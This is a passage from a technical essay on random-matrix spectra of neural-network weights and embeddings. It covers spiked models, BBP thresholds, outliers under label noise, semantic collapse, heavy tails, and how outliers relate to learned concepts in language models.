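The teacher strength needed to produce an outlier first falls, as the student learns the fast directions and its initial weights fade there. It then rises as noise enters through the slow directions. A teacher weaker than about 1.7 never produces an outlier, one stronger than 6.6 produces a lasting outlier, and one in between produces a temporary outlier. For θ = 6, the outlier should exist from about t = 0.3 to t = 160. Coeurdoux and colleagues simulated this case with N = 500 and averaged 20 runs. The outlier emerged from the bulk and later merged back into it, and the bulk had the predicted shape throughout.

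If all input directions have singular value 1, the required strength has a simple formula,

θ² > 1/(eᵗ − 1)² + N/(2M),

where M is the number of examples (author's derivation from their equations). The right side only falls with time, because the initial weights fade while the ratio of teacher to label noise stays fixed. Once an outlier has appeared, it cannot disappear. A temporary outlier therefore requires unequal input variances, and Coeurdoux and colleagues found that the difference has to be large enough. When the smaller singular value is close to 1, only the permanent and the missing outlier remain.

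The presence of an outlier also gives little information about how accurately the student has recovered v. The overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and v is zero when the outlier emerges from the bulk and zero again when it merges back, so the overlap must peak in between. Coeurdoux and colleagues call the time of this peak the optimal stopping time, and in their numerical work they found only one peak for each θ. They leave open how close this time is to when test error is lowest. Practitioners usually monitor test error to decide when to stop training early.

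The exact thresholds apply to A + Aᵀ, a symmetric matrix that is easier to analyze than A. Studies of weight matrices normally use the singular values of A, for which the boundaries between the regimes will differ. Applying the condition for rectangular matrices to A gives a required strength of about 1.5 at t = 5 and about 10 at the end (author's calculation). The temporary outlier therefore also appears in the singular values of A, and a wider range of teachers produces it.

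Two checks by Coeurdoux and colleagues suggest that the effect does not depend on having exactly two input variances. They drew the singular values of X from a power law between 0.1 and 5, with N = 400 and eight runs, and saw the same three outcomes. They also analyzed the case of fewer examples than input dimensions. Some directions then have no input, so their weights stay at their initial values, which widens the bulk and makes a temporary outlier disappear sooner. All of this evidence is from linear students and artificial data. Word2vec has no labels in this sense, so the closest counterpart to label noise in a word embedding would be the errors in M*.

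### A concept lost without noise

The fourth mechanism does not require errors or irrelevant variation. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three artificial languages in which every context is unique and has exactly one correct next word. Long contexts in real text rarely repeat, so language models mostly learn from examples of this kind.

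Each input in the simplest language consists of a unique ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible answers, such as "red circle", each a single symbol. The loss treats all wrong answers alike, so it does not encode that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

Zhao and colleagues compared the inner products of the model's last-layer vectors with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share. In the collapsed pattern, inputs with the same answer have identical vectors, and the vectors for different answers are all equally far apart. The theory of neural collapse, which describes classifiers trained to almost zero loss, predicts the collapsed pattern when all answers are equally frequent. After 30 passes through the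 800 examples, the vectors followed the semantic pattern, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes, that correlation had fallen and the correlation with the collapsed pattern had risen. The largest models showed both phases most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the semantic phase.

The colour direction has four difference vectors, one of which is "red circle" minus "blue circle". In the semantic pattern all four are identical, and the largest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix accounts for 100% of the total. In the collapsed pattern they are perpendicular to one another and all eigenvalues are equal, so the largest accounts for 25% (author's calculation). The SNR of Karkada and colleagues would not register this change, because it divides by the mean nonzero eigenvalue and so equals 1 in both cases.

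In the collapsed pattern, a linear probe can still separate red from blue perfectly, because the answer determines the colour. But the colour direction is no longer special, because colour is just one of the 35 ways of dividing the eight answers into two groups of four, and the probe can separate all of them equally well (author's calculation).

The semantic phase comes first because inputs share tokens. Each of the six shades occurs in about 133 of the 800 examples, while each ID number occurs in one. A training step that adjusts the "dark red" vector moves all 133 examples together, so differences between colours grow much faster than differences between individual examples (author's argument). Zhao and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified model that sums an input's token vectors and scales the result to length one. Under certain conditions on the initial weights, the first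 training step changes the inner products in the direction of the semantic pattern. They also proved that any global minimum of the loss has the collapsed pattern.

The collapse requires the scaling to length one. Without it, the simplified model converges to a semantic arrangement. When vector length is unlimited, a model can keep lowering its loss by making the vectors longer, but when length is fixed, it has to spread the answers as far apart as possible (author's interpretation).

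The result was less complete in the other two languages. In one, where sentences follow a fixed template and some word classes are much more common than others, the semantic pattern weakened late in training but other regularities remained. In the other, where a word's position in a grammatical tree determines the category of the next word, models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the semantic pattern than wider ones did. The collapse was also strongest near the output, and semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers.

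These experiments concern vectors for whole contexts, not the rows of an embedding matrix, and they involve thousands of passes through a small data set. Large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the semantic phase ever ends with so few passes.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The SNR curves of Karkada and colleagues cannot separate irrelevant variation from corpus noise, because every point comes from the same M*. Computing M* again from a second sample of similar text would help. In each set of embeddings, one would subtract the average difference vector from each pair's difference vector and compute the Gram matrix of the residuals, which does not depend on how the embeddings are rotated. Differences between the two Gram matrices should come from corpus noise, since irrelevant variation should be the same in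 both samples.

The table lists this and other tests. The entries are the author's predictions from the four models.

| Mechanism | Deviations with a second sample of data | Effect of more data | What restores the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variation | The same | Decline remains | Keeping only the leading eigen-features |
| Corpus noise | Different | Decline begins at a larger dimension | Keeping only the leading eigen-features |
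| Label noise | Different, but again in weak input directions | Temporary outlier becomes permanent | Discarding weak input directions |
| Change of arrangement | The same | Decline remains if training continues long enough | Nothing in the last layer, though earlier layers may keep the concept |

If corpus noise is the cause, four times as much text should double the dimension at which analogies break down, because sampling errors shrink as the square root of the amount of text. The decisive test for label noise is to rescale the inputs to equal variance in all directions before training, which should prevent an outlier from disappearing. A change of arrangement would turn difference vectors perpendicular to one another even though the data contain no errors. All of these tests require checkpoints from a single training run, since comparing models of different sizes cannot test for label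 noise or a late change of arrangement.

### When the decline should not occur

A strong enough signal stays visible despite label noise, however long training lasts. In the two-variance model with as many examples as input dimensions, the teacher's strength must exceed 6.6. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples if the input strengths stay the same. With 21% more examples than dimensions, the teacher of strength 6 from the simulation would therefore produce a permanent outlier (author's calculation). Advani and Saxe point out that overtraining cannot occur when each example is used only once, because every new example gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. In their model, overtraining is worst when the number of examples equals the number of weights.

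More data does not reduce irrelevant variation, but a concept can remain prominent if its shared difference is large or the later eigen-features add little variation. With the noise variance of 1.7/k used above, a concept with a signal energy of 13 would still exceed the total noise after 1,000 eigen-features (author's calculation).

Stopping early avoids the decline under all four mechanisms, but no single stopping time suits every concept. Eigen-features with small eigenvalues grow much later than those with large ones, so the best time to stop for a broad distinction may come before a finer one has appeared.

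## Do the matrices of trained deep networks look like spiked matrices?

A random bulk with a few outliers describes the weight matrices of some small networks well. It describes large networks less well, because their spectra often fall off gradually, with no clear edge between bulk and outliers. The token embeddings of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, do show a bulk and roughly 10 to 30 outliers. However, the law that matches this bulk is so flexible that the match is only weak evidence that the bulk is noise.

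### The embedding matrix of GPT-2

GPT-2's embedding matrix has 50,257 rows, one per token, and 768 columns. In *How Does Attention Help?*, Seddik (2026) subtracted the mean from each column and computed the eigenvalues of EᵀE/V, where E is the centred matrix and V is the number of tokens. Centring removes the vector shared by all tokens, which could otherwise produce a large outlier eigenvalue.

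The Marchenko-Pastur law leaves little room for variation in a matrix with so many rows. If every entry were independent noise with variance σ², all 768 eigenvalues would lie between about 0.77σ² and 1.26σ² (author's calculation). Moderate differences in variance between directions are enough to stretch the spectrum beyond this band. Seddik instead used a generalization by Silverstein that allows the noise to have any covariance matrix. Let g(z) again be the average of 1/(z − λₖ) over the eigenvalues, and let δ = d/V. The generalized law is then

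g(z) = average over τ of 1/(z − τ(1 − δ + δz·g(z))),

where τ runs over the eigenvalues of the noise covariance. If they all equal σ², the formula reduces to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

Seddik estimates the covariance from the embedding matrix itself and calls the agreement between the predicted and measured bulk "near-exact". The comparison is a histogram with a curve drawn over it, with no numerical measure of fit. About 10 to 30 eigenvalues lie above the bulk. The count depends on which eigenvalues one includes in the noise covariance, and Seddik gives no rule for choosing them.

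He offers the spectrum as support for a simpler model, in which tokens fall into two classes on either side of a single signal direction and the noise is isotropic, meaning it has equal variance in every direction. The appendix with the GPT-2 test also describes the result as signal plus "isotropic noise". But the curve he fitted allows unequal variances, and his conclusion acknowledges that unequal variances agree better with the experiment.

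### Could the fit have failed?

With V = 50,257 and d = 768, δ is only 0.015. The factor 1 − δ + δz·g(z) is therefore close to 1 for a broad spectrum, and g(z) is nearly the average of 1/(z − τ). The law's output is then almost the same as the input spectrum, so close agreement is nearly guaranteed when the input comes from the same matrix.

The remaining discrepancy follows from the variance of the eigenvalues, which under the law equals the variance of the τ plus δ times the square of their mean. If the measured bulk eigenvalues have a standard deviation of half their mean, using them as the τ gives a predicted bulk whose standard deviation is only 3% larger, too small a difference to notice in a histogram. A matrix with smoothly decreasing singular values and no random component would pass the same test (author's calculation).

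The law still cannot reproduce a spectrum narrower than the Marchenko-Pastur band, or details finer than the blur that random sampling causes. For example, if all 768 singular values were equal, the measured eigenvalues would form a single narrow peak, but the law would predict a band from 0.77 to 1.26 times their value. Real embedding matrices are unlikely to have spectra this narrow or this finely detailed.

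A more demanding test would draw 1,000 tokens at random, estimate the covariance from the other 49,257 and predict the spectrum of the small sample. With so few rows, the band for noise of equal variance would run from 0.015 to 3.5, so randomness would account for much of its width. The prediction would fail if, for example, rare tokens had much longer vectors than common ones. Success would show that the rows behave like independent draws with a shared covariance, though the bulk could still contain meaningful differences between tokens (author's suggestion).

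The Marchenko-Pastur law can also fail without any learned structure. Seddik shows this for attention, the part of a language model that forms weighted averages of token vectors. A collection of these averages has a wider bulk of eigenvalues than the law predicts, even when the token vectors are pure noise, because all the averages draw on the same limited set of tokens. In his simulation with 500 dimensions, 800 tokens and 1,000 sequences, the limited vocabulary raises the variance of the bulk eigenvalues from 0.5 to 1.125 times their squared mean (author's calculation).

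### From bulk and spikes to heavy tails

Research on whether trained weights look random predates the work on embeddings. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the spectra of weight matrices from many deep networks, including several trained by other groups. They examined the layers that transform a network's internal vectors, not tables of token vectors.

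One of their small image classifiers has two layers with 512 × 512 weights each. Before training, the eigenvalues of the second of these filled a band that ended at about 3.2. After training, the band was about as wide, but several eigenvalues lay beyond it, the largest at about 7.2. In the spiked model, these values correspond to a spike with s² almost seven times the BBP threshold and an overlap of 0.85 between the top singular vector and the true direction (author's calculation). The noise is probably what remains of the random initial weights.

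Martin and Mahoney arranged the spectra they saw into what they call "5+1" phases:

| Phase | Shape of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | A bulk that follows the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | Eigenvalues begin to leak past the edge of the bulk |
| Bulk+spikes | A bulk and a few clearly separate outliers |
| Bulk-decay | The edge of the bulk begins to dissolve into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | Eigenvalues thin out roughly as a power law, with no clear edge |
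| Rank-collapse | One or a few huge eigenvalues, with almost nothing left in the other directions |

Older and smaller networks, such as LeNet5, reached the phase with a bulk and spikes. AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network that Martin and Mahoney examined had heavy-tailed weight matrices. They described the change as the loss of a size scale that separates signal from noise, and speculated that all large, well-trained networks would have heavy tails.

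They also moved a miniature version of AlexNet through the phases by changing the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectrum changed from random-like to heavy-tailed and accuracy on new images improved. They needed an extreme penalty on large weights to produce a rank collapse. The spectrum's shape therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size. Heavy tails may not be the cause of the better accuracy, because smaller batches also make each step noisier and, for the same number of passes through the data, require up to 250 times as many steps (author's argument).

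Martin and Mahoney modelled heavy-tailed spectra using random matrices whose entries are themselves heavy-tailed. If the chance of an entry larger than x falls as x^(−μ), with μ below 4, the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^(−1−μ/2). They used these matrices to stand in for strong correlations between weights, and did not claim that individual weights are that extreme. The spectrum alone cannot show whether a heavy tail comes from correlations or from very large individual weights, but shuffling the entries of the matrix can. Shuffling destroys correlations and leaves every entry's size unchanged, so a tail that survives it must come from a few very large weights (author's argument).

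Evidence from 2026 does not settle whether their description holds for language models. Seddik found a bulk and outliers, but this need not contradict the description, because he examined an embedding matrix and a freely chosen noise covariance can fit a heavy tail as easily as any other smooth shape. A second group measured the layers of a small language model and reported gradual decay, which they attribute to the statistics of words.

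### Why language produces power laws

Zipf's law states that the k-th most common word in a text occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to k^(−α), where α is close to 1. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, derived a power-law spectrum from it. Let pₖ be the frequency of the k-th token and vₖ its embedding. The covariance of the token vectors that pass through a model is

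Σ = p₁v₁v₁ᵀ + p₂v₂v₂ᵀ + ...

If the vectors all had length one and were exactly perpendicular, each vₖ would be an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue pₖ, so the eigenvalues would follow the same power law as the word frequencies. Only 768 vectors can be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so Huang and colleagues assume nearly perpendicular vectors and prove that the result holds for any fixed k as the number of dimensions grows.

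The derivation applies to running text, in which "the" appears millions of times, whereas each token appears only once in the embedding matrix. Under the same assumptions, with random vectors, its spectrum would be close to a Marchenko-Pastur bulk with no power law (author's argument). Zipf's law therefore explains why the inputs to a layer have a power-law spectrum, but any power law in the embedding matrix needs a separate explanation.

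The table separates what Huang and colleagues assumed, derived and measured.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Token frequencies fall as k^(−α), with α above 1 | Assumed, with support from earlier studies of text |
| Token vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular | Assumed |
| Covariance eigenvalues of running text fall as k^(−α) | Derived from these assumptions, for fixed k and very large d |
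| The singular values of a layer's gradient decay at least as fast as those of its inputs | Derived as an upper bound, for errors of limited size |
| All directions after a chosen rank r behave like noise | Stated as a theorem, but the proof has a gap |
| Spectra in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model decay gradually | Measured, without a reported exponent |
| Rounding to 4 bits makes the spectrum flatter | Proved under further assumptions and measured in simulation |

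Their abstract goes further and calls power-law decay a requirement for encoding meaning. The derivation cannot support this claim, because nearly perpendicular vectors do not capture similarity of meaning. With such vectors, "king" would be no closer to "queen" than to "Tuesday", and there would be no concept directions (author's argument).

The measurements are better evidence for a gradual decay than for a power law with Zipf's exponent. Huang and colleagues call the decay "log-linear", which usually means a straight line on a plot with one logarithmic axis, and such a line indicates exponential decay. A power law gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

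Their values for the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value) allow a rough check. A power law over 768 dimensions would give a stable rank of 7.2 for α = 1, 5.4 for α = 1.1 and 2.5 for α = 1.5 (author's calculation). The measured value was 2.52, which would require a steeper decay than word frequencies usually have. In another comparison, after 100 training steps, the stable rank was 1.08, so a single outlier direction held 93% of the total squared size.

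### Where does the noise begin in a power law?

Huang and colleagues divide the spectrum at a rank r. They call the average of all later eigenvalues the noise level and apply the BBP threshold for covariance matrices, which is the noise level multiplied by 1 + √(d/N) for N tokens of text. According to their theorem, the first r eigenvalues lie above this threshold and all others lie below it. But as d grows, the noise level shrinks towards zero while eigenvalue r + 1 stays fixed, so that eigenvalue must eventually exceed the threshold. The proof misses this because it assumes that every eigenvalue after r tends to zero (author's argument).

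An example with d = 768, N = 768 and eigenvalues k^(−1.1) shows how much depends on the choice of r. With r = 10, the noise level is 0.0036 and the threshold is 0.0073. The first 87 eigenvalues exceed this threshold, including 77 that were counted as noise. Counting those 77 as signal lowers the noise level, and the first 163 eigenvalues then exceed the new threshold. Repeating this step, r settles only at about 240, nearly a third of all dimensions. Even then, the largest "noise" eigenvalue is more than three times the smallest, so the formula for equal noise does not really apply (author's calculation).

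The location of the cut then depends mostly on the noise. If the kth squared singular value s² of the signal is proportional to 1/k, halving the standard deviation of the noise lowers the threshold for s² by a factor of four, so about four times as many directions exceed it (author's calculation from the threshold for a few spikes). If the signal instead consists of a few strong spikes already well above the threshold, halving the noise adds no new directions.

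Rounding weights to fewer bits adds noise of known size, which makes this effect easier to study. Huang and colleagues simulated a 4-bit number format and compared the result with ordinary 16-bit training. The relative distortion was 2% to 5% for the largest 30% of singular values and rose to about 18% in the tail. The stable rank increased from 2.52 to 2.71. Rounding therefore distorts the weak directions most, relative to their size, but these figures do not measure how much the model's predictions depend on those directions.

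### When the number of spikes grows with the matrix

The usual spiked model keeps the number of spikes fixed as the matrix grows, but a language model may use a substantial share of its dimensions for signal. Forner and colleagues calculated the whole spectrum for this second case. They add independent noise to a signal matrix with r equal nonzero singular values, where r is a fixed fraction of the smaller dimension. Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not fully rigorous, but it gives the same equation as an earlier theorem.

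With a few equal spikes, the outliers all converge to one value and the noise bulk keeps its Marchenko-Pastur shape, but with many, the bulk changes shape and the outliers spread into a separate continuous band. In one of the paper's examples, the matrix is twice as tall as it is wide, a fifth of its dimensions carry signal, and every signal has a squared strength of 10 in units where the noise variance per column is 1. The outlier band then runs from about 8.7 to 14.3 (author's calculation from the paper's approximation). Anyone who saw such a band in a trained network might conclude that the signals differed in strength, but noise alone can spread the outliers this way when the signals are equal.

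For the same matrix shape, a single spike separates from the bulk at a squared strength of 0.71, but when a fifth of the dimensions carry signal, the band separates only at 1.81 (author's calculation from their equation). When nearly every dimension carries signal, the required squared strength falls to 1.0, and the few directions without signal split off at the lower end of the spectrum.

In GPT-2's embedding matrix, 10 to 30 outliers are only 1% to 4% of the 768 dimensions. Even so, if they were equally strong and the noise had equal variance in every direction, they would need a squared strength about 40% to 60% above the ordinary BBP threshold, which assumes only a few spikes, to separate from the bulk (author's calculation).

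Forner and colleagues also consider a signal that fills every dimension and has a power-law spectrum. They let the density of its squared singular values fall as x^(−2), so the k-th largest falls as 1/k, close to Zipf's law. In their calculations and simulations, the upper part of the noisy spectrum keeps this power law. Ordinary noise plus a power-law signal can therefore produce a heavy-tailed spectrum without the heavy-tailed random matrices that Martin and Mahoney used.

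Forner and colleagues tested these predictions only on simulated Gaussian matrices. They cite earlier work suggesting that signals may fill a considerable share of the dimensions in neural networks, but they do not fit their formulas to trained weights. A natural next test would use a teacher-student model, where the experimenter can set the number of signal directions and check whether the student's spectrum splits where the theory predicts (author's suggestion).

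| Matrix examined | Bulk law | Outliers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 embedding matrix | Generalized law with a covariance estimated from the same matrix | About 10 to 30 | The shape fits, but the test could hardly fail |
| 512 × 512 layer of a small image network | Marchenko-Pastur | Several, the largest at 7.2 with a bulk edge at 3.2 | Looks like a spiked matrix |
| Layers of AlexNet, Inception and other large networks | Heavy-tailed | No clear edge to count from | Does not look like a matrix with a few spikes |
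| Layers of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model | None fitted | Not counted; one direction dominates early in training | Undecided |
| Simulated matrices with many spikes | Altered bulk from the many-spike theory | A continuous band | Fits the theory, which is untested on trained networks |

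## What can an outlier tell us about what a language model has learned?

An outlier shows that some process has pushed a matrix consistently in one direction. That direction may represent a concept, but it may also be a by-product of training that makes the model's predictions worse. The absence of an outlier is just as ambiguous, because a model can depend on parts of a weight matrix that look like pure noise. To find out whether a model uses a direction, we have to change the model and observe its output.

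### Outliers that training creates by accident

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, found outliers without useful signal in a teacher-student model. The teacher's output depends on only one direction of the input, ξ. The student has a layer of k neurons and a second layer that combines their outputs, and it updates its weights after every example. The labels contain no errors and each example occurs only once, so neither label noise nor repeated examples can explain the outliers.

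Each neuron's weight vector has a part along ξ and a remainder. Let F⊥ be the matrix of these remainders, with one row per neuron. It is useless for the task, because the target does not depend on the parts of the input that it multiplies. Training changes it anyway. After each example it becomes

F⊥ − (η/k)·v·gᵀ,

where η is the step size and g is the part of the input perpendicular to ξ. The vector v has one entry per neuron, which is the student's error times the neuron's second-layer weight times the slope of its activation function.

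The vector v lies along similar directions at many steps, because all neurons share the same error and their second-layer weights change slowly. The changes therefore add up to more than noise, even though g is a new random vector each time. If v were constant, the total change after many examples would be v times a sum of random vectors, a matrix of rank one. In a network with as many neurons as inputs and a training time proportional to both, the resulting eigenvalue grows in proportion to the network's size. If v pointed in an unrelated direction at every step, the largest eigenvalue would stay bounded (author's calculation).

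In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue of F⊥F⊥ᵀ averaged 63, while before training the bulk of the eigenvalues ended at 4. Halving the network's size roughly halved this eigenvalue, so it is not a small-sample effect. It accounts for only 5.5% of the total squared weight in F⊥, but it is 40% as large as the squared weight along ξ.

In the full weight matrix, the useful weights along ξ would produce an eigenvalue of about 160. If the useful and accidental patterns involved different neurons, an analyst would see two outliers far above the bulk, only one of which would concern the target. If they involved the same neurons, they would merge into a single outlier whose input direction has an overlap of only 0.71 with ξ. Some merging is likely, because the entries of v contain the second-layer weights as a factor, and Demir and Doğan find that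 the weights along ξ also align quickly with the second layer (author's calculation).

The accidental outlier makes the student's output vary with parts of the input that are irrelevant to the target. For an approximate version of the student, Demir and Doğan prove that this can only add to the test error. In a simulation with 300 inputs, freezing the directions of the useless weights gave a lower test error than ordinary training, although the useful weights grew at a similar rate either way. Freezing also stopped the useless weights from growing in length, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the outlier. The proofs assume smooth activation functions, but the simulation used ReLU, which is not smooth.

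Demir and Doğan could identify the accidental outlier because they knew ξ. With a real model, one could instead train a second copy from different random weights on different examples and compare the outliers. In their setting, the inputs and the initial weights are distributed the same way in all directions perpendicular to ξ, so the accidental outlier points in a new random input direction each time, while ξ stays the same. The dimensions of an embedding matrix have no fixed meaning across training runs, so for embeddings one would compare how the words are ordered along the outlier direction (author's suggestion).

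Some misleading outliers pass this check. Mu and Viswanath found that the leading directions of word embeddings partly encode word frequency. Frequency is a stable property of the text, so a frequency direction should appear in every run. Frequency also helps predict words, so the model has learned something real, though not the concept an analyst may have had in mind. An analyst could detect such a direction by correlating the words' positions along it with the logarithm of their frequency (author's suggestion).

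### Information at the bottom of the spectrum

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weight matrices of three language models (Google's BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia and Meta's Llama-8B) with the Marchenko-Pastur law. Besides the usual large outliers, some matrices had singular values below the noise band.

These low outliers are possible because the band of a non-square matrix starts well above zero. For independent noise in a 3,072 × 768 matrix, the band runs from about 28σ to 83σ (author's calculation), so training can push a singular value out at either end. The band of a square matrix reaches down to zero, so no singular value can fall below it. Many of the low outliers were in the layers that expand the model's internal vectors and then shrink them again, whose matrices are far from square.

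Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with the principal directions of the layer's inputs to see whether the low outliers reflect the data. In one layer of BERT, the best match had a cosine above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum, but much lower inside the noise band. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.12 (author's calculation).

*Small Singular Values Matter* then tested whether Pythia depends on these directions. It sorted the singular values of each matrix by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in all matrices of the same type, and measured how much the perplexity rose on a collection of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly for every type of matrix. In the expanding and shrinking layers, removing the smallest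 tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. The published version adds that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

A direction with a small singular value can still matter, because the layer's output along it is the singular value times the size of the input along it. If the singular value is a third of the typical size but the inputs are ten times as large as usual, the direction contributes more than three times the typical amount (author's argument). The spectrum of the weights includes the singular values but not the input sizes.

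Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. However, the difference could also arise because fine-tuning may repair the damage from an earlier removal. The Pythia result also shows that small singular values can matter in a model without any fine-tuning (author's argument).

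A method called LASER raises a language model's accuracy on some tasks by deleting the small singular values of carefully chosen weight matrices. LASER finds these matrices by trial and error, but Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) found in *Compress to Impress* that the gradient of the loss with respect to each singular value shows which matrices to reduce. For a singular value with singular vectors u and v, this gradient is uᵀDv, where D is the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If it is positive, a small decrease in the singular value lowers the loss. Unlike the singular value, the gradient depends on the task, so it is a more direct measure of whether the direction helps.

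A weight matrix that fits the Marchenko-Pastur law perfectly may contain no learned structure and still be necessary for everything the network does. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained a small ten-class image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trainable. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers of each network. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with random layers fell to chance, because its later layers had adapted to the particular random weights in the first two.

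A concept can also escape notice because it is too weak to produce an outlier, although averaging labelled examples would reveal it.

### When every direction passes the threshold

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) applies the spiked model to training. Each row of the matrix is one update, the change in all of the language model's parameters from one step to the next. The matrix has only 10 to 30 rows but, for the larger models, about 100 million columns.

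Under the threshold for word pairs, a component that all updates share becomes detectable in a matrix with 10 rows and 160 million columns when it is only 0.5% as long as a typical noise vector (author's calculation). Almost any persistent tendency in training is stronger than that, so the threshold cannot separate important directions from unimportant ones.

Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the direction. If s² is ten times its threshold value, the top singular vector on the update side has an overlap of 0.99 with the true vector, so we know very well how strongly each update contains the signal. On the parameter side, the overlap is 0.0025, and the estimated direction is almost entirely noise. Raising this overlap to 0.5 requires a shared component about 32% as long as a noise vector (author's calculations).

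Xu argues that noise is negligible because the smallest observed singular values, 12 to 80, are 9 to 300 times the threshold. The comparison does not show this, because the threshold applies to the strength of the spike, while an observed singular value also includes noise. In a matrix of pure noise with 10 rows and 160 million columns, every singular value would be about 65 times the threshold. Xu's threshold values of 0.2 to 1.5 are also doubtful, since the paper's formula gives about 0.000003 for the stated step size, batch size and number of parameters (author's calculations). One could measure the noise directly by computing several updates from different batches at the same point in training.

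Xu separates dominant from weaker directions at the largest ratio between consecutive singular values, rather than at the threshold. In a 51-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, the largest ratio was 1.79, after the second singular value. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, it was 1.12, after the third. Independent noise of equal variance would make all the singular values agree to within about 0.05%, so it cannot explain either ratio. But some ratio is always the largest, even in a spectrum that decays smoothly. If the k-th singular value were proportional to 1/k, the first ratio would be 2 even though there would be no boundary between two groups (author's argument).

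The number of dominant directions also depends on the training algorithm, so it cannot be a count of what the model has learned. The same 51-million-parameter model had two when trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, and one when trained with Muon, a newer optimizer.

The ratios may still help track training. Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded every observed case of grokking (a sudden late improvement on new examples), in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without it. That finding does not depend on the BBP threshold. According to Xu, the threshold would matter for much longer windows, much stronger noise or single layers with around a thousand parameters. It also matters for a matrix of thirty word pairs in 200 dimensions, whose shape is far less extreme than that of the update matrices.

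### When relations become linear during pretraining

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured when linear structure appears in language models. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by

o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the model's internal vector for the subject, for example "France", and o is the final vector from which it predicts "Paris". The matrix W is the average derivative of o with respect to s over eight examples, multiplied by a factor chosen for each relation. This is a broader kind of linear structure than a concept direction. If all pairs had the same difference vector, W would be the identity matrix and b would be that difference.

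They tested the approximation by using it to edit the subject's vector and checking whether the model then produced the answer for a different subject. After a successful edit, for instance, the model outputs "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as Miles Davis's instrument. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

Merullo and colleagues compared these scores with how often subject and object occur together in the training text. For OLMo, a family of open models, they counted the co-occurrences up to each of eight checkpoints, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The correlation between causality and the average number of co-occurrences was 0.82. The average causality score exceeded 0.9 once a relation averaged about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations above these thresholds had high scores even at early checkpoints, so the number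 of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the stage of training. But the study did not vary the frequencies experimentally, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

The link is strong enough that a statistical model could use measurements of the linear maps to predict how often an object occurs in the training text. For relations the model had not seen, about 70% of these predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Its predictions of co-occurrence counts were hardly better than guessing the average.

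These numbers resemble a BBP threshold, but the study does not test one. It measures neither a noise level nor a spectrum of difference vectors, and 0.9 is a chosen cut-off. The BBP threshold also depends on how many word pairs an analyst stacks, unlike the number of co-occurrences that a model needs to learn a relation (author's argument).

A spiked model could describe the learning itself, with a relation emerging as sampling errors shrink. If the noise variance in each dimension is inversely proportional to the number of co-occurrences, the number needed for a given shared difference grows as the square root of the embedding dimension. OLMo-7B has more embedding dimensions than OLMo-1B, so it should need more co-occurrences, but it needed about a quarter as many. The models also differ in other ways, so this result does not refute such an account of learning, but it does not support it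 either (author's argument).

Staats and colleagues tracked the singular vectors of Pythia's weight matrices through pretraining. In one middle block, the largest singular directions of every type of matrix had begun to align with the principal directions of their inputs by update 1,000 of 143,000, within the period when He and colleagues saw the unembedding matrix reorganize. The smallest singular directions of the shrinking layer aligned much later, so some of what training adds late is not noise.

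The type of matrix that combines the outputs of the attention mechanism lost its early alignment, and Staats and colleagues suggest that the model moved the information to other matrices. This is the closest of these checkpoint results to a signal that appears and then fades, but it concerns the main directions of the inputs, not a particular concept. The comparison with the Marchenko-Pastur law tests whether a matrix looks random, and the study does not predict when an outlier should appear or disappear.

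A direct test would take the difference vectors at each checkpoint, estimate |m|² and σ² from half of the word pairs, and use these estimates to predict the outlier and its overlap in the other half. The outlier should disappear when the signal falls below the BBP threshold. Because this threshold depends on the number of pairs, the outlier should disappear at different checkpoints for different numbers of pairs (author's suggestion).

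### From detectable to used

Even if an outlier corresponds to gender, appears in every training run and does not merely reflect frequency, the model may not use it. Three kinds of intervention can provide evidence that the model uses it.

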